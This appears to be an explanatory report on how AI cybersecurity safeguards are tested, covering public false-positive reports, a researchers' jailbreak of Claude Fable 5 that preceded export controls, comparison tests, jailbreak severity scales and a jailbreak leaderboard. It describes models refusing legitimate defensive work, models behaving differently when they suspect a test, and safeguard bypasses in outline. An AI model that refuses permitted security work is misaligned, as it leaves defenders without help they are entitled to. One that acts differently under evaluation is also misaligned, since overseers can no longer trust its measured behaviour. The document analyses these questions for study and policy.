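The results go out of date quickly. Anthropic calls its figures for Fable 5 a snapshot from early June, so they predate its July and August changes to the classifiers.

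Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor, and thezvi suspects that this lowered its scores on some biology tests, though a lack of skill could also explain them. A model that notices a test might refuse a suspicious file to pass what it takes for a safety test, or it might analyse the file because it has recognised that the danger isn't real.

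The most important gap for malware analysis is in the choice of tests. Anthropic's cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both report prompt injection tests of coding, web browsing and computer use, and OpenAI tests similar situations. These tests measure whether hidden text can redirect a model towards something harmful, such as stealing data. A model that stops work as soon as it meets the hidden text gets a good score because the attack has failed, even though stopping is what an attacker who uses trigger text wants.

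Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes a sample of defensive work that covers tasks such as secure coding, patching and incident response, but it doesn't mention files in which an attacker has planted text about weapons. Neither of the two Anthropic cards has a section on whether such text can stop a defender's analysis, so a security team has to run its own test to find out.

### What public checks find first

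Security researchers were reporting false positives within two days of Fable 5's launch, according to *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026). Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force wrote that the model refused anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, thought the safeguards reacted to keywords. Anthropic agreed that the filters were stricter than ideal.

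10a Labs had instead concluded from its structured test that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an attack and not only to risky words. Both observations may be correct. 10a Labs tried to get help with ransomware, so its test could show that the classifiers recognise a real attack, but not how often they react to similar words in a harmless blog post.

Public checks also use the actual product, with its apps, memories and connected tools, whereas a red team often tests a simplified or substitute system. Members of the public bring inputs that no planner would think of. A team writing test cases for cybersecurity safeguards would hardly have included the bare greeting that Famulare reported, and the Hades file came from attackers rather than a test designer.

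Even a single report of an unexpected failure, which leaves its frequency unknown, is often enough to justify a proper test.

### Bug bounties and shared tests

Bug bounties combine the variety of public checks with fixed tasks and scoring. In Gray Swan's competitions for Anthropic, participants all faced the same tasks but chose their own approach. The organisers recorded failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas a collection of screenshots has no such record of failures.

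When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of these jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

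This route doesn't suit trigger text, because a file that makes Fable 5 refuse gives nobody a new ability to attack. It would score close to zero on the first two criteria even if it stopped every scanner that relied on the model. Developers could accept harmful false positives as a separate kind of report, scored by how many defenders are affected and what gets past them.

Shared test sets can turn individual discoveries into repeatable measurements. Gray Swan built a prompt-injection benchmark using attacks from its competitions, and Anthropic and OpenAI report results on it. Security companies could do the same with captured malware. A user who sees a refusal would report the file's hash, and a security company would add the sample and its comparison files to a collection with controlled access. Developers could then run the whole collection before each release and publish how often their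 models refused, without publishing the weapons text.

| | Public check | Systematic red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A file or question that someone happens to have | A defined harm and attacker |
| Time needed | Minutes | Days to months |
| System tested | The product as customers use it | The product, the model alone or a close substitute |
| Number of attempts | Often one | Dozens to about 100,000 |
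| Legitimate requests | Often what the user was trying to do | A separate test set, if the team includes one |
| Scoring | The user's own judgement | Rules written in advance |
| Evidence for outsiders | Usually a screenshot | Methods and totals, seldom the prompts |
| Main weakness | Chance, selective posting and missing controls | Blind spots in the plan, and results that age |
| Best use | Discovering an unexpected failure | Measuring how common a failure is and whether a fix works |

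## Can one demonstration justify a decision about a model?

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it, and the company switched it off for everyone. The controls followed a report in which Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws despite its cybersecurity safeguards. This was a narrow demonstration by professionals, who took it to Anthropic instead of posting it online. It showed the model helping when its safeguards should have stopped it, which is the opposite of the X user's case, where the chat paused over a legitimate question about malware.

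### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the days after the launch on 9 June from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding in a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

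On Friday 12 June, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm Washington time, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access by about 10 pm.

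The two sides disagree about how much chance Anthropic had to respond. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the conversations with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took place after the company had learned that the controls were coming.

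Talks in Washington the next week ended without agreement. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier.

### What the researchers had shown

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, received the report privately from Anthropic and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tried Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but accepted another request, which Moussouris considers ordinary defensive work. It then took several manual steps to turn the output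 into scripts that test whether a repair works.

Anthropic's description of the same result sounds more alarming. Anthropic says the model identified a number of flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two descriptions may both be accurate, because a good way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent. The same script can therefore be a defender's test and a demonstration of an exploit.

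The planted flaws were a useful part of the design, because the models could not have read about them in training.

### The arguments for and against the controls

The government published few of its reasons. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account in a post on X on 13 June. He presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

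According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his claim that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Sacks rejected Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, because he thought anything that let people use a cyberweapon had to be serious.

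Nolan reports that an administration official also told Axios the government had not acted against other companies' models because they did not exceed the capability level of Mythos and so did not pose the same risk. This argument concerns what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, so it doesn't depend on whether the flaws in Amazon's report were hard to find.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the shutdown that the demonstration involved a small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model resist every jailbreak. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process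 set out in law.

Moussouris went further and argued that the behaviour was not a bypass. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and in her view no one could remove the model's ability to help with this without making it worse at defence. Her view of the report deserves some weight, even though Anthropic chose to ask her for it, because she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software.

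Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their signatures are evidence of how much defenders valued the models, not of what Amazon had found.

The demonstration may not have been the only reason for the controls. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5's release. Trust had suffered after Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the administration was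 acting on objective security concerns, given its open hostility towards Anthropic. Sacks denied that the controls were linked to earlier disputes.

### The same test on other models

A technique can get past a model's safeguards without making anyone more dangerous. A tester can check whether Amazon's technique got past the safeguards by comparing Fable 5's responses with and without it. The tester also has to give the same code to other models an attacker could use instead, to see whether the technique gave the attacker anything new. Amazon's researchers had tried two other Anthropic models, but the officials' public explanations included no results from those models or from any competitor's.

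Anthropic ran this control and published the results when the government lifted the restrictions. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic named eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

If these results are right, the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, and taking Fable 5 offline did not end public access to that ability. That is strong evidence that this output was not an emergency.

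But Anthropic had a great deal to gain from the result, because it was preparing to list its shares and its most powerful models were off the market. It published the names of the models but not the number of runs, the requests or the scoring. "Could identify" might mean that a model found a flaw in nine runs out of ten or in only one, a difference that would matter to an attacker. Moussouris, who had read the report, also expected other leading models to find the same flaws, but she does not describe running the test herself. An independent tester with access to the report could settle this part of the dispute in a few days.

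Even a perfect repetition would leave the government's larger worry open. Every model can find an easy flaw, so easy flaws can't show whether the technique also unlocks the abilities that set Mythos apart. For that, a tester needs a second set of flaws, which Mythos 5 usually finds and weaker models usually miss. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Easy flaws found, of 20 | Hard flaws found, of 20 |
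|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 18 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Fable 5 with the technique, if the bypass is narrow | 19 | 1 |
| Fable 5 with the technique, if the bypass is serious | 19 | 14 |

The last two rows are identical for easy flaws. After a narrow bypass, the classifiers still stop the harder work, so the user gets no more than Opus 4.8 would have provided, whereas a serious bypass gives the user something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, which is true of the flaws in the report, but it has not published a test like the one in the right-hand column.

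The two sides were therefore partly answering different questions. Anthropic and Moussouris judged the danger of what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while Sacks and the administration official judged the danger of what someone might obtain the same way. A government could reasonably order a short pause because of what someone might obtain, since waiting for complete tests is risky if attackers may already be using the bypass. But Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, and the case for a suspension that long depends on the comparison with other models and on the harder flaws. Officials published neither.

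*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a standing procedure for such cases. Two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They would wait for these results before judging its severity and choosing a response, which could range from a patch to cutting off public access. Under this procedure, someone other than the developer would have run the missing control before the decision was made.

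### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops the described technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean at most one failure in 1,000 attempts instead of ten, but Anthropic's post doesn't support the extra digit. Both figures apply to only one technique and don't show how the classifier responds to variations invented later.

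Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own comparison. So for the flaws in the report, the classifier changed which model answered more than it changed what the user could learn. The classifier would be useful in harder cases, if the technique ever worked on them.

The extra false positives affected ordinary programmers. Anthropic gave no rate, but *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports complaints within days that coding tasks were more restricted than before. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this. In June she had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which was partly wrong, because Anthropic did block the technique. But she had also warned that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra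 false positives support that warning.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing malware, which they should always block
- High-risk uses, such as developing exploits, which they should block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate professionals
- Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, many of which they block because of the safety margin
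- Benign uses, including debugging, repairing simple flaws and the reverse engineering of malware, which they should allow

By this standard, most of Amazon's finding was low-risk, but the exploit code was of a kind that Anthropic intended to block, even if other models could easily write it. Under the same list, working out what a malicious file does is a benign use, so if a cybersecurity classifier paused the X user's chat, Anthropic would count the pause as a probable false positive. Making a classifier stricter after a demonstration like Amazon's can therefore cause scanners to refuse to analyse more malware, whether or not it contains trigger text.

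According to Anthropic, CAISI's view is that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. Yet the Commerce Department, of which CAISI is part, had ordered the controls because of a gap in the earlier version. Both positions can be right if the safeguards were strong overall but had one weakness. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not say what standard the model had met. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

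### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the difficulty in June was that "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trivial slip to the loss of all safeguards. Software security has long had a common scale for the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but AI companies had no such scale for jailbreaks. In July, Anthropic published one that it has been drafting with its partners, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

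Reviewers score a finding on each of the draft's four criteria and add up the scores. Anthropic did not publish a score for Amazon's finding, but the public accounts suggest how it would fare:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets abilities beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Several flaws, but apparently one kind of task |
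| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes little effort or skill | The researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Easy after June, because public accounts discussed it |

If the first criterion, capability gain, is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how broad or well known the technique is. Anyone who accepted Anthropic's comparison would rate Amazon's finding CJS-0. Anyone who thought the technique could reach flaws that only Mythos finds would rate its capability gain high, and perhaps its overall level too. Using the scale in June would have shown both sides which test to run, but it would not have ended their disagreement.

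The score also depends on the date, since Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software; the flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious if nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak today would have a capability gain of zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rubric gives a minimum score, which reviewers can raise, for example when a jailbreak has no quick remedy, but cannot lower.

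CNAS has four similar criteria. Three are how many subjects a jailbreak works in, how dangerous the resulting information is and how many people could reproduce the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or also for long tasks in which the model acts by itself. As Moussouris describes it, Amazon's technique was not deep, because people had to do part of the work by hand.

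The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since taken up the idea. It has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though it is not clear how much Anthropic contributed. The new version scores four criteria from zero to three, two for how serious a jailbreak is and two for how likely someone is to find and use it. Capability gain again limits the total. A score of three for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, so for Fable 5 the natural comparison would be Mythos 5.

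The Forum is still collecting comments on the framework and advises against relying on it yet. It also says that a score of zero means ordinary security practices should deal with the jailbreak, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

A shared scale doesn't settle who does the scoring. Adam Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update the safeguards. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. If the developer also runs the comparison that determines capability gain, it can in effect set the score to zero, even if it acts in good faith. Scores would be easier to trust if an outside group repeated the comparison for any finding that might lead to a shutdown or a change in the safeguards.

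### A public test on the day of the return

*Fable 5 still helps plan cyberattacks after its big comeback, researcher claims* (Sharma, 2026) summarises a blog post that the independent researcher Alec Armbruster published on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back. Armbruster argued that the model would still help plan cyberattacks. He reported that it had produced a detailed plan for a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that would exploit known weaknesses in internet-connected equipment. He saw no apparent change from the model's behaviour before the suspension.

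Unlike the X user, Armbruster also tried GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which declined or failed to complete the task. This makes his result more informative than a single screenshot, because it suggests that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap that the other three models did not share. But the prompts were only "comparable", so differences in wording could explain some of the difference in results. "Declined or failed" also combines refusals with attempts that went wrong for other reasons. He used Fable 5 through Cursor, a programming tool that passes requests on to Anthropic, and such tools can add their own instructions.

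Anthropic found that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, which bears directly on capability gain. In Armbruster's test, the other models mostly didn't do it, but a refusal isn't evidence that a model lacks the ability. A refusal also doesn't show that an attacker would have been stuck, because the weaknesses were already known. A high score for capability gain would require evidence that the plan was better than what an attacker could put together from existing tools and public information.

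Sharma writes that Armbruster had found the same behaviour weeks before the suspension, which is puzzling because the public had access to Fable 5 for only three days before it went offline. Armbruster may have found it weeks before the model's return, or tested another model first. As of 2 July, no other researcher had confirmed the result and Anthropic had not responded to it. The post was enough to justify a proper test by someone else, but not a decision about the model.

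Later that month, FAR.AI published a comparison on a much larger scale. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models under the same conditions. The attacks combined publicly documented techniques, and the harmful requests covered weapons as well as cybersecurity. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject:

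| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found after more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found after more than $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem greatly depends on the weakest models attackers can reach, because an attacker can move to another model when one refuses. That is also a reason to test other models before withdrawing one. FAR.AI's result makes it less likely that Fable 5's safeguards had a broad weakness that anyone could exploit with published methods. It doesn't refute Armbruster or Amazon's researchers, because a technique that works on a few tasks falls far short of FAR.AI's threshold.
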